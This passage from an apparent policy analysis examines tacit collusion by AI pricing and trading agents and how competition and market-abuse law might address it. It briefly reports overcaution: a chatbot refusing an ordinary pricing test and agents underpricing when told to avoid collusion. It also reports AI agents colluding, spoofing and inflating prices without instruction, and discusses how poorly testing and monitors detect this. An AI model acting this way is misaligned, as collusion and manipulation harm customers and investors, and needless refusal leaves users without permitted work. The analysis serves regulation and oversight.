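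The failed instruction to prefer earlier profits suggests that a model may not follow such a rule. Even a model that followed it would need information about its cost and how its sales would change at other prices. When Keppo and colleagues gave their DeepSeek sellers the demand formula for a single round, 88 of 100 prices were within 5% of the competitive price. Without the formula, a seller with no rival tried prices as high as $5 and took 224 rounds to settle near the most profitable price.

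A general ban on collusion asks for more, because the model also has to recognise collusion when it occurs. The evidence on this is poor:

- In half of Lee's all-DeepSeek runs, prices settled close to the competitive level after repeated undercutting. The sellers' notes described this as tacit collusion, just as they did in the runs with high prices.
- GPT-5 nano sellers used "collude" or "collusion" in only 0.1% of their notes, although they charged the highest average price of any group.
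- In a test by Fish and colleagues with a single seller and no competitor, Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of three runs, partly out of concern about manipulating prices.
- ChatGPT assured the same researchers that it would not help a merchant collude, and explained that this meant setting prices "in collaboration with competitors". A seller that keeps its price high without contacting anyone does not clearly break that promise.

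A model that understood the word better would still lack the facts about demand. Once prices had settled in Lee's markets, Claude sellers changed theirs in only 3% of rounds. A seller's 20-round history would therefore often show the same prices and sales 20 times, which is too little information to tell a collusive market from a competitive one. A merchant could ask the model to keep experimenting, or estimate demand separately and include the estimate in the prompt. But a merchant with a good estimate could have ordinary software enforce a price cap instead of relying on the model to interpret a ban.

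## Competition law and high prices without an agreement

An instruction to obey competition law would not stop a language model from colluding tacitly, because tacit collusion is generally legal. In the United States and the European Union, rival firms may each charge high prices in the expectation that the others will too, provided they have not agreed to do so. Fixing the same prices by agreement is a crime in the United States, punishable by up to 10 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $100 million for a company, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

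### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) that judges read these words together as requiring an agreement. Plaintiffs seldom have direct proof of one, so they may rely on circumstantial evidence.

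Two Supreme Court cases set the limits. In Brooke Group (1993), a dispute over price-cutting between cigarette makers, the Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". In Twombly (2007), consumers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Court rejected the complaint because it described only parallel conduct, which each company might have chosen alone. The boundary is still unclear. Page points out in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* that the Court still counts a "tacit agreement" as an agreement, even though it treats mere interdependence as lawful.

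Plaintiffs with only circumstantial evidence must show parallel conduct and further evidence of an agreement. As such evidence, the Third Circuit lists a motive to fix prices, conduct against a firm's own interest and signs of a traditional conspiracy. But when there are few sellers, they all have a motive to keep prices high and a reason not to undercut each other, so evidence of the first two may show only interdependence. A judge with only a price record has much the same difficulty as a designer trying to calculate a penalty from it.

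European law is slightly broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. In Suiker Unie (1975), a case about sugar producers, the Court of Justice held that each firm must decide its policy independently. Firms may adapt intelligently to what competitors do or are likely to do, but they may not have direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's conduct or reveals their own plans.

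The Court applied this distinction to prices in Wood Pulp (1993). The European Commission had found that pulp producers colluded, based partly on their announcements of similar prices at similar times before each quarter. Court-appointed experts concluded that the market's structure could explain the pattern. The Court ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation, and that announcing prices to customers was not in itself unlawful contact between the producers.

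Two separately trained Q-learning sellers appear to act legally under both distinctions, because each adapts to the other's public price and they exchange no other information.

### Turner's question about the remedy

In *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962), Donald Turner, a law professor who later headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, considered whether courts should treat such conduct as an agreement. According to *Game Theory and the Legal Analysis of Tacit Collusion* (1993), Turner saw "considerable appeal" in settling the matter by definition but argued against a ban.

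One reason was that the firms had done nothing unusual. A seller in a crowded market sets its price according to market conditions, and nobody blames it for that. A seller with a single rival does the same, but its market conditions include the rival's likely response.

Turner also asked what a court could order the firms to do instead. Suppose a judge finds both sellers in the two-firm market charging the monopoly price of 1.925. The judge could order each to set its price without considering how the other will respond, but no sensible manager could obey. Or the judge could order them to charge 1.473 and revise the figure whenever costs or demand changed, which would turn the court into a price regulator. Turner thought breaking up the firms made more sense than either order.

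Software makes it possible for firms to obey the order that Turner considered impossible to obey. Managers cannot forget that a rival will match a price cut, but an engineer can remove rivals' prices from a program's inputs, and an inspector can check that they are gone. The order would have worked reasonably well on the original Q-learning sellers, which charged much less when they had no memory of past prices, but not on the programs that Baek and colleagues studied, which never used rivals' prices and could still reach the monopoly price.

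A reward penalty on every price above 1.473 leaves the other half of the dilemma unchanged, because it is price control carried out by software. Whoever sets the limit needs to know as much about costs and demand as Turner's judge would.

### Posner and Kaplow on deterrence

Richard Posner, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, replied to Turner in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969). Posner denied that having few sellers automatically leads to high prices, because each seller has to choose to keep its price up and does so only if it expects to gain. When one firm raises its price in the hope that others will follow, and they do, he saw something like an offer and an acceptance, which could count as an agreement even if nobody had spoken.

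On this view, a court can make firms pay damages large enough that tacit collusion is no longer profitable, without having to tell them what to charge. A firm that then lowers its price is taking the expected damages into account rather than ignoring its rivals, as Turner feared.

American courts did not adopt this approach. In 2015 Posner himself wrote the appeals court opinion that ended a case against mobile phone companies over the price of text messages, in which he restated the rule that tacit collusion does not violate section 1. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, has taken the argument for this approach further, and complains that later commentators cite Posner without seriously engaging with what he wrote.

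In *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013), Kaplow argues that coordinated high prices harm customers whether or not the firms talked. A rule based on communication may even target the wrong markets, because it is most lenient where coordination is easiest and perhaps most harmful. Two similar firms with visible prices can often coordinate without talking, while a larger group of dissimilar firms may need meetings and may still fail.

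Kaplow also argues that Turner's objection applies to ordinary cartels. If a court orders a cartel to stop meeting, its members may keep the same prices tacitly, and the court still has not told them what to charge. Nobody concludes from this that cartels should be legal. The law relies on fines and damages to deter them, and Kaplow sees no reason why these could not also deter firms that coordinate silently.

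Anthropic's experiments with selling agents illustrate Kaplow's point about communication. A court could find an agreement in the messages of the agents with a private channel, but not in the price-matching of the agents without one. If prices had been equally high in both cases, customers would have been equally harmed.

### Deterring a firm whose software learns

Posner's comparison with offer and acceptance fits self-learning programs badly. In tests by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, trained Q-learning sellers nearly always responded to a rival's price rise by cutting their own price, which would amount to rejecting the offer under his comparison.

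The argument about choice is stronger when applied to the firm that uses the program. The firm chooses the software, its inputs and how it learns, and decides whether to keep using it once profits rise. Some of these choices can strongly affect prices. In the simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, short-sighted sellers charged competitive prices if they also learned from the prices they had not charged. Damages do not change the program's reward directly, but they could give firms a reason to choose such designs.

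However, the firm cannot always predict the effects of its choice. The same trained program produced high prices with one rival and nearly competitive prices with another. A firm liable for the outcome may be too cautious, like the GPT-5 mini sellers that charged barely more than cost when told to avoid collusion.

Setting the size of the fine is easier than deciding which sellers to fine. In the two-firm market, each seller earns 0.114 more per round at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. If an authority catches the sellers in one round out of 50 on average, the fine has to exceed 50 times that gain, or 5.7, to make collusion unprofitable. If the authority wrongly finds collusion equally often in a market where customers see the products as more different and the competitive price is 1.925, a fine of 5.7 would cost each seller an average of 0.114 per round, more than a third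 of its profit.

Kaplow accepts that mistaken findings can discourage legitimate conduct and wants authorities to weigh that harm against the benefit of deterrence. The same trade-off arises when courts infer a secret agreement from circumstantial evidence. But his proposal works only if authorities can distinguish coordinated prices from competitive ones. It also does not settle what to do about high prices caused by learning errors, which may involve no coordination for damages to deter. The economist Joseph Harrington would instead ban certain pricing rules, so that authorities would not have to judge prices case by case.

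### Hotels with the same software

Courts have more evidence of agreement when competitors use the same software, because each competitor has at least an agreement with the supplier. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors coordinate through a common supplier or customer. Here the supplier is the hub and the competitors are the spokes, but plaintiffs must also show an agreement among the competitors, known as the rim.

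Two appeals courts have considered this question in cases about hotel software from Cendyn. In the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Bea (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that several hotels licensing the same pricing software and then charging more was not enough to violate competition law. According to an article on the legal website Mondaq, the plaintiffs had by then abandoned their hub-and-spoke claim, so the court ruled only on the combined effect of the separate licences.

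In July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed a hub-and-spoke claim against casino hotels in Atlantic City to continue. It was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private price and occupancy data, knowing that its competitors did the same, and accepted the recommended rate 90% of the time. Staff needed special permission to override a rate. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy fell 8% while room revenue rose about 22%.

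Empty rooms are especially costly for a casino hotel because guests also gamble. The Third Circuit therefore treated the hotels' failure to cut rates as evidence of something beyond the caution expected of sellers in any market with few competitors. The hotels could still win, because the court had to assume the allegations were true and has not established how the software works.

Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus among courts that a claim can go ahead if competitors allegedly gave the supplier of a pricing tool sensitive private data, which it pooled to recommend prices. Under the same consensus, courts will dismiss a claim that the competitors agreed with one another if no data were pooled. In September 2026 Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, similarly advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the outputs go and whether competitors'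 private information affects prices.

Sharing a supplier without pooling data is likely to become common. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence, *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*). Two merchants could easily use the same language model to set prices, as the sellers did in Fish and colleagues' simulated market. If neither merchant's private data reach the other's pricing agent, the shared model looks more like a spreadsheet program that both use. The Third Circuit distinguished such separately used tools from the alleged hotel scheme.

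### RealPage and the pooling of rental data

The largest dispute over shared pricing software concerns RealPage, which recommends rents to American landlords. Renters sued the company and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

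The federal government brought its own case in August 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage and the landlords unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their pricing. The software allegedly included "guardrails", rules that overrode its ordinary calculations and tended to raise rents. RealPage settled in November 2025 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, and the court approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

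The settlement limits what the software can use and how it can influence landlords:

| Part of the software | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | It can use the owner's own private data and public data, but not competitors' private data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training its models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not come from an active lease |
| Geographic detail | Existing models cannot distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on sensitive private data cannot distinguish areas within the country |
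| Rejecting a recommendation | RealPage cannot prevent or hinder it |
| Accepting recommendations automatically | Each landlord must set its own conditions |
| Limits on rent changes | They must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own |

RealPage must also stop collecting competitors' private data through surveys for use in its pricing software. A monitor will check its compliance for at least three years, and can do so by examining the software and its data, without knowing what a competitive rent would be. Most of the limits could be built in as hard constraints. Like a ban on cancelling orders, they forbid specific actions and inputs instead of an outcome.

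The settlement was designed to address the exchange of information that the government complained about, not every cause of high rents, so landlords can comply and still charge more than competitive rents. In Baek and colleagues' simulation, Boston landlords used only their own prices and sales, which the settlement would allow, and most ended up charging more than the competitive benchmark.

Other cases over RealPage's software continue. Morrison Foerster reports that a federal court has let a bipartisan group of state attorneys general pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords. The District of Columbia has agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

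### State laws on common algorithms

Some states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing tools. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans users and distributors from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommendations.

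California also made it easier to bring a case. Plaintiffs must still describe a plausible agreement, but their complaint does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This helps people who suspect a secret agreement but have no access to the software, though it does not make independent action illegal.

New York's law covers only rental housing but requires less proof of coordination. It applies to software that collects information such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations can break the law without ever contacting another landlord.

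The New York law would not cover two landlords who each train their own program on their own records, because no service collects information from both. California's definition might cover two firms that buy the same learning program and let it read each other's public prices, but they would break the law only if there was also a conspiracy or coercion.

### Collective dominance in Europe

Article 102 of the EU treaty offers another way to challenge tacit collusion that does not require an agreement. It bans the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, confirm that this collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination alone.

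The Commission looks for four conditions. The firms must be able to reach a common understanding of how to coordinate and to observe whether the others keep to it, and they must have a reason not to deviate. Outside competitors and customers must also be too weak to disrupt the arrangement. The Commission can show that firms have a reason not to deviate without proving that anyone threatened or carried out retaliation. It may be enough that each firm knows a price cut would provoke similar cuts and bring it no benefit.

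These conditions resemble the economists' narrower definition of collusion, so high prices with other causes may not meet them. Among Q-learning sellers in the two-firm market, a simple price cut usually lost money, but a longer plan would have been profitable. It is unclear whether this would count as enough deterrence. Sellers that fit demand curves to their own sales cannot observe their rivals, so they would probably not meet the conditions even if they charged the monopoly price.

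The European Commission says that tools from online platforms or other third parties may help dissimilar firms coordinate, and that artificial intelligence may make rivals easier to observe in markets that would otherwise be less transparent. In a footnote, it suggests that it may find this kind of collective dominance more often as more firms adopt algorithms, which can help them coordinate even in complicated markets. The footnote is not limited to algorithms from a shared supplier, so it could in principle cover separately trained programs.

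Collective dominance is not illegal in itself, so the Commission must also prove an abuse. It generally does not have to show intent, which helps when nobody told the software to collude. Marinova (2025), in *Collective Dominance Under Scrutiny*, criticised the draft guidelines for borrowing their framework from merger control without addressing a challenge specific to Article 102. In merger control, the Commission assesses whether firms are likely to coordinate in future, but in an Article 102 case it must prove conduct that the law already forbids.

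The guidelines deal only with exclusionary abuses, such as predatory pricing, that harm competition by shutting out rivals. Two sellers that merely keep prices high exclude nobody, and their profits may attract new competitors. Excessive pricing is the more natural charge against such sellers, and the European Commission notes that the same test for dominance applies to this and other abuses. The Commission acknowledges that it has rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination. The guidelines bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority points out, though they may guide national authorities and courts.

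To prove that a price is excessive, an authority has to compare it with a benchmark, such as the firm's costs or the prices in a similar market. Either comparison can mislead unless the authority knows how readily customers switch between products.

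## Market abuse law and trading agents that never agreed

Competition law generally applies to rivals that keep prices high only if they have an agreement or a dominant position. Traders on financial markets must also obey market abuse law, which can apply without either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually known as the Market Abuse Regulation, bans insider dealing, unlawful disclosure of inside information and market manipulation, and it leaves competition law unaffected.

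The simulated traders of Dou and colleagues make a good test case for the ban on manipulation. In the earlier example, an asset usually worth $100 will pay $112, and two competing informed traders each order 400 units, raising the price to $108. Suppose two firms' learning agents each settle on 300 units, without any contact between the firms, and the price rises only to $106.

### Orders that show too little demand

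Under Article 12(1)(a), manipulation includes a transaction, an order or "any other behaviour" that gives, or is likely to give, "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. Spoofing fits this easily, because a spoofer's large orders show supply or demand that does not exist. The agents' orders are genuine, because each agent is trying to buy its 300 units and pays for them.

The orders might still mislead by showing too little demand, but only to people who expect the traders to compete. Two competing traders would move the price two thirds of the way to the asset's true value, so an observer who assumed competition would infer from a $6 rise that the asset was worth $109, which is $3 too low. An observer who knew that the traders were holding back would double the rise and get the correct value of $112.

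However, competing traders also hide part of what they know, since their price stops at $108. Pension funds and other large investors split their orders for the same reason, to avoid moving the price against themselves. If showing less demand than one has were misleading, most large investors would be manipulating the market.

The regulation has a narrow exception for traders who show legitimate reasons and conform to an accepted market practice that a supervisor has formally established. This exception would not reliably protect everyone who splits an order, so courts have good reason to interpret "misleading" narrowly. However, the European Union wanted a definition that could adapt to new trading strategies, and the regulation's examples of manipulation are not exhaustive.

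### An abnormal or artificial price

Article 12(1)(a) also covers behaviour that secures a price "at an abnormal or artificial level". This fits the agents' conduct better, because it requires no misleading signal and their restraint does change the price. In IMC Securities (2011), decided under the previous law, the Court of Justice held that an abnormal price need not last for any minimum time.

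The difficulty is deciding what a normal price would be. If an authority used the asset's true value of $112, even the competitive price of $108 would look too low. If it used past prices and the agents had been holding back for years, their price of $106 would look normal. The right benchmark for detecting collusion is the competitive price, compared with which only the agents' price is too low, but using it requires the authority to know how many traders were informed and what each of them knew.

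Market makers that keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices come closer to a recognised form of manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2015) lists abusing market power to hold this gap at an artificial level as an indicator of manipulation. The simulated market makers of Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, whose quotes sometimes settled at almost twice the competitive price, had a similar effect on investors. But an indicator only gives a supervisor grounds to look more closely, and it is doubtful that an agent abuses market power if it merely stopped experimenting too soon.

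The competitive gap is also hard to establish. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110, and a fifth of customers know which. These informed customers buy only when it is worth $110, while the others buy or sell at random. A market maker then breaks even by selling at $102, because the higher value is 60% likely when a customer wants to buy. If two fifths of customers are informed, it breaks even at $104. A selling price of $104 is therefore competitive when two fifths of customers are informed, but $2 too high when only a fifth are.

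### Units the agents did not order

The harm in the example comes from the 200 units that the two agents did not order. Article 2(4) of the European Union's regulation covers "actions and omissions", but an omission normally breaks the law only if there was a duty to act. For example, a company that issues shares must promptly publish inside information about itself. A trader has no duty to buy more of an asset that looks cheap, and if the trader's knowledge counts as inside information, the trader must not trade on it at all.

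Article 2(4) alone is therefore unlikely to make holding back illegal. A prosecutor might not need it, since placing an order for 300 units is an action, but would still have to explain why that order is manipulative and one for 400 is not.

### Acting in collaboration

Article 12(2) lists specific examples of manipulation. One covers traders who, alone or as "persons acting in collaboration", try to dominate the buying or selling of an asset, if their conduct tends to fix prices or otherwise make trading unfair.

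The agents do not fit this description well. The regulation's examples of people who collaborate include a broker who devises an abusive strategy for others and a developer who writes software with a trader to make abuse easier. These people have a shared purpose or at least some contact, whereas the two firms have neither. A supplier that built both agents to hold back would be a much clearer case.

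Dominance is another obstacle. A trader who corners a market buys so much of an asset that others have to accept their price, whereas each of these agents takes a smaller position than it would under competition. A group of market makers might dominate the supply of quotes, and European competition law accepts that firms can become collectively dominant through tacit coordination alone. But the Market Abuse Regulation is worded differently, and a court would still have to decide whether agents that only observed each other's prices had acted in collaboration.

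### Intent in Europe and the United States

Article 12(1)(a) does not require intent or even knowledge, unlike the ban on spreading false information, which applies only to people who knew or ought to have known that the information was false. If a learning agent discovers spoofing by itself, as Byrd's did, its owner can break Article 12 even if nobody at the firm wanted it to spoof. Lack of intent therefore does not protect the two informed agents in an administrative case. Their main protection is the difficulty of showing that their orders were misleading or that the price was artificial.

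For criminal liability, a separate EU directive from 2014 requires the member states it covers to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. A firm whose agent learned to hold back could usually deny intent, though less convincingly if it had discovered the behaviour and kept the agent running. The legal scholar Alessio Azzutti and two co-authors have argued that the law fits self-learning traders badly because it relies on traditional concepts such as intent. This criticism applies most strongly to criminal liability.

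American law relies more heavily on intent. In a traditional manipulation case under the Commodity Exchange Act, the authorities must show that the accused could influence prices, that an artificial price existed, and that the accused caused it and specifically intended to. Under a 2011 rule, recklessness is enough, but that rule covers fraud and similar deception. In securities law, the Supreme Court has linked manipulation to intentional conduct designed to deceive or defraud investors. Coscia's programmer could testify about what Coscia had asked for, but the programmer of a profit-seeking agent might truthfully say that nobody had asked the agent to hold back.

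An artificial price is no easier to prove in the United States, where courts look for a price that does not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand. In 2018 a federal judge rejected a manipulation case against the trading firm DRW, whose bids had affected the settlement price of a futures contract. The bids were genuine offers to trade, and the judge would not treat the price as artificial merely because DRW had wanted to influence it. Agents that place genuine orders without trying to influence the price would be even harder to prosecute.

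### Manipulation and weak competition

Some learning agents do behave like manipulators. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes simulated agents that can plan ahead. When an asset becomes more valuable, they buy until its price has risen further than the news justifies, then sell to traders who follow the trend. Article 12(2) mentions orders that send a misleading signal by starting or reinforcing a trend. The agents never agree on this scheme, but each one's trading record contains the purchases that push the price too high and the sales that follow. A supervisor could build a case against either agent from that record, and a designer could try to penalise the pattern.

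Agents that hold back because of a price trigger harm the market in a similar way, by making its prices less accurate, but their methods are different. After a large price move, they retaliate by trading more aggressively. If both agents order 400 units, the price rises to $108, which is closer to the asset's true value. A supervisor who searched the records for retaliation would therefore find rounds in which prices were more accurate than usual.

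Agents that hold back because of bad luck during training are simply poor competitors. A court that treated their small orders as manipulation would also have to explain why an overcautious human trader was not a manipulator.

### What supervisors require and what they only discuss

Three European supervisors addressed learning algorithms in trading in the first half of 2026. The Dutch financial markets authority (AFM) came closest to discussing tacit collusion. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) warns that self-learning algorithms could arrive at tacit collusion by trial and error, which could widen the gap between buying and selling prices and raise trading costs. The AFM gives no example from a real market.

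The study is exploratory and creates no new rules, but the AFM expects firms to be able to prove that their safeguards still work after an agent has entered the market and after retraining. It suggests that firms keep records of each version of a model, its retraining, any changes to its objective and any human intervention. The AFM also doubts that designers can solve the problem through the objective alone, because harmful behaviour may survive even when the objective includes integrity constraints, and later training can weaken those constraints. It therefore wants supervisors to monitor how models behave and interact in live trading.

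The AFM suggests that regulators may need to reinterpret the phrase "any other behaviour" in Article 12 to deal with people who feed false data to trading models. It does not propose the same for tacit collusion, and it leaves open whether supervisors need further powers to act when interactions between models disrupt a market.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, deals more directly with firms' daily obligations. It explains existing rules to national authorities and is not itself binding, though many of the rules are. Firms must test their algorithms before using them and after any material change, to ensure that the algorithms do not contribute to disorderly markets or facilitate abuse. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine learning component, and warns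 that many small adjustments can add up to a material change. A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains solely responsible for complying with these rules.

The briefing also covers artificial intelligence, and ESMA (2026) said in its announcement that this coverage should help supervisors assess new risks. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, ESMA encourages supervisors to check whether firms consider their use of AI in their required annual self-assessment. Compliance staff should understand how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, and firms should account for the risks of reinforcement learning when they design the controls that check orders before they reach the market.

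Some of these controls are hard constraints. Macfarlanes says firms should, where possible, build in "hard blocks" that automatically stop orders outside set limits. These blocks can stop an agent from sending an enormous order by mistake, but they can't stop agents from holding back by placing smaller orders, because any maximum that allows an order of 400 units also allows one of 300.

The British supervisor, the FCA, goes least far. Its *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (2026) describes possible futures and states that it is neither a prediction nor regulatory guidance, so it requires nothing of firms. It suggests that interacting agents could collude, spoof or trade on inside information without anyone intending it, and that human analysts might fail to detect their strategies. In one scenario, a firm tells its agent to increase the firm's holdings, and the agent starts a scheme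 to inflate a price and then sell. The UK kept the EU's definition of manipulation after Brexit, and this scheme would fit that definition much more easily than two agents that each order too little.

### What a firm can find by testing its own agent

A firm can find many kinds of manipulation by testing an agent alone. Spoofing, for example, leaves orders and cancellations in the agent's own record, and a simulated market that reacts to orders is enough to provoke it. Restraint in trading also leaves some evidence, but is harder to interpret.

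Suppose a firm runs its agent on recorded market data and sees it order 300 units. Once the asset has paid $112, the firm can work backwards from the price of $106. If there was little other trading, the other informed trader must also have ordered about 300 units. The agent's most profitable order would then have been 450 units, earning $2,025 instead of $1,800. The firm can therefore discover, without seeing its rival's software, that its agent gave up $225.

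The firm cannot tell from this why the agent held back. The agent may have learned that larger orders provoke retaliation, or it may have had bad luck with them during training. The firm cannot use recorded rivals to distinguish between these explanations, because recorded rivals do not react to the agent.

A simulation with two copies of the agent would provide better evidence, because the firm could force one copy to place a larger order and observe the other's response. But the result might not carry over to the market, just as the Q-learning sellers' high prices did not carry over to unfamiliar rivals. The agent might collude with its copy but compete against another firm's agent, or it might learn to hold back only with a different rival.

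This limits what the existing rules can achieve. ESMA wants supervisors to be able to link abusive trading to a specific strategy, and firms to be able to test each strategy. But if the restraint depends on how two firms' agents respond to each other, both firms could test their own strategies carefully and find nothing wrong. A supervisor with access to both agents could test them together, but would first have to know which two to choose.

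### Whether evidence of communication should still matter

Goldstein also says it is not enough to study each algorithm in isolation, because each one learns from an environment made up of other algorithms. He argues that regulators have looked for evidence of communication or intent because they believed that people could hardly sustain collusion without talking. Learning agents may collude without either, so he concludes that regulators may need to change their approach.

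The argument is sound but incomplete, because pairs of human sellers have also colluded tacitly in laboratory experiments. Doubt about tacit collusion was also not the only reason for requiring an agreement. Turner's question about what a court should order the firms to do arises whether people or programs set the prices.

Goldstein is also confident that the simulations apply to real markets, because an agent, unlike a person in an experiment, has no information about whether it is in a laboratory, which removes one reason its behaviour might differ. Real markets can still differ from simulated ones in how noisy they are and in which other agents are trading, and both factors affected the experiments' results.

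Goldstein's proposal would change competition law more than market abuse law. Under Article 12(1)(a), European authorities can already act without evidence of communication or intent. To act against the two agents in the example, they would still need evidence that the price should have been $108, and he does not suggest how they could obtain it.

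## Proposed tests for a single algorithm and rules for a whole market

Courts ask for evidence of communication partly because they cannot observe a manager's strategy, but they could in principle inspect a pricing program's strategy. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) therefore proposes banning certain pricing rules, whether or not the firms have agreed on anything.

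### Banning rules that punish rivals

Like Calvano and colleagues, Harrington counts high prices as collusion only if a reward-punishment scheme sustains them. Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price, and both follow the same rule: charge the high price if both charged the same price last round, and the low price otherwise. They will keep charging the high price. If one of them cuts its price, both charge the low price for a round and then return to the high one. Harrington would ban this rule, but not a rule of always charging the high price, because that rule doesn't punish a seller for cutting its price.

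An inspector could read a Q-learning seller's rule from its table by looking up the price with the highest value in each situation. The inspector could learn much less from a neural network's code, so they would instead feed the network invented price histories, changing only the rival's prices, and record its responses.

Deciding which responses count as punishment is harder. The table applies the test to the two-firm market, with sellers whose prices had settled at about 1.78. The trained sellers' replies come from Calvano and colleagues' experiments, except for the last row, which comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

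| Rival's last price | Most profitable reply in a single round | Trained seller's typical reply |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.78 (no change) | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| 1.74 | 1.58 | 1.54 |
| 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 1.925 | 1.66 | 1.51 |

After a cut to 1.62, the trained seller charges exactly what a competitive seller would, so an inspector who tested only that cut would find nothing wrong. The other rows show a departure from competition only because they include the most profitable reply, which the inspector would have to calculate from an estimate of demand.

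Harrington wants a ban to cover a large share of colluding programs and a small share of competitive ones, and suggests comparing the two shares. When collusion is rare, a ban that does well on this comparison can still cover more competitive programs than colluding ones. Suppose a ban covers 80% of colluding programs and 5% of competitive ones, a ratio of 16. If 50 of 1,000 programs collude, the ban would cover 40 colluding programs and about 48 competitive ones.

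Harrington expects the two groups to be fairly easy to separate, because a program can estimate demand, respond quickly to market conditions and tailor prices to customers without trying to influence its rivals. The German petrol stations are a difficult case for this view, because quickly matching a rival's price cut is ordinary competition but also discourages cuts. He proposes to settle such questions by using simulations to find features that occur with high prices but not with competitive ones, then banning those features and rerunning the simulations to see whether prices fall.

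Programs that make no threats would pass Harrington's test, and so comply with the ban, even if they charged the monopoly price. The sellers that fit demand curves to their own sales, for example, do not respond to rivals' prices. Harrington accepts this because he does not regard a high price as collusion in itself.

A stricter ban on using rivals' prices could make matters worse, because sellers in Wu and Zeevi's model may miss the competitive price if they ignore rivals' prices. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) recommends separating the information a program needs to set good prices from the information that predictably helps it coordinate. Some restrictions on data may still be worthwhile. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* finds that when sellers change prices at different times,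 collusion depends strongly on what information their programs use. Harrington says his ban should not cover every program that responds to rivals' past prices.

In the United States, he suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the ban under a law against "unfair methods of competition", which does not require an agreement. A firm could also test its own program regularly, or impose a hard constraint that prevents it from adopting a banned rule. The test evaluates one program at a time.

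The test might work better on simulated traders than on sellers. In Dou and colleagues' simulated market, each round's asset is new, so the previous price has no bearing on its value. An agent therefore has no obvious competitive reason to trade more aggressively after a large price move. On a real exchange, past prices often contain useful information, so the same response would be harder to interpret. Agents that trade cautiously because of bad luck in training would pass the test in either market.

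Harrington has since developed a test, summarised in Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, for whether a group of firms unlawfully agreed to adopt the same supplier's pricing algorithm. If they did, the algorithm's prices should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should on average charge more than other firms. The test could help in a case about shared software, but it does not address programs that firms chose and trained separately.

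### Auditing the profit a seller gave up

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose to examine a seller's results instead of its program. A seller that responds competitively to its market should have little to gain from changing the prices it charged. Their measure, calibrated regret, is the most that the seller could have added to its average profit by replacing each price with another one wherever it occurred:

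regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u(σ(pₜ)) − u(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, T is the number of rounds, σ is a list of replacement prices, and u is the profit in round t with the rivals' prices unchanged.

Suppose both sellers in the two-firm market charge 1.925 in 60 rounds and 1.473 in another 40. In the first 60 rounds, either seller could have earned 0.412 per round instead of 0.337 by charging 1.66. In the other 40, it could not have earned more by changing its price. Its regret is therefore 0.6 × 0.075, or 0.045 per round, about 15% of its average profit.

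This measure avoids some of the errors of a penalty on high prices. A seller that charges 1.66 while its rival charges 1.925 has no regret, because 1.66 is its best reply. Two sellers that both charge 1.925 also have no regret if that is the competitive price in their market. The auditor needs to know how much each seller would have sold at other prices, but does not need to know the competitive price in advance.

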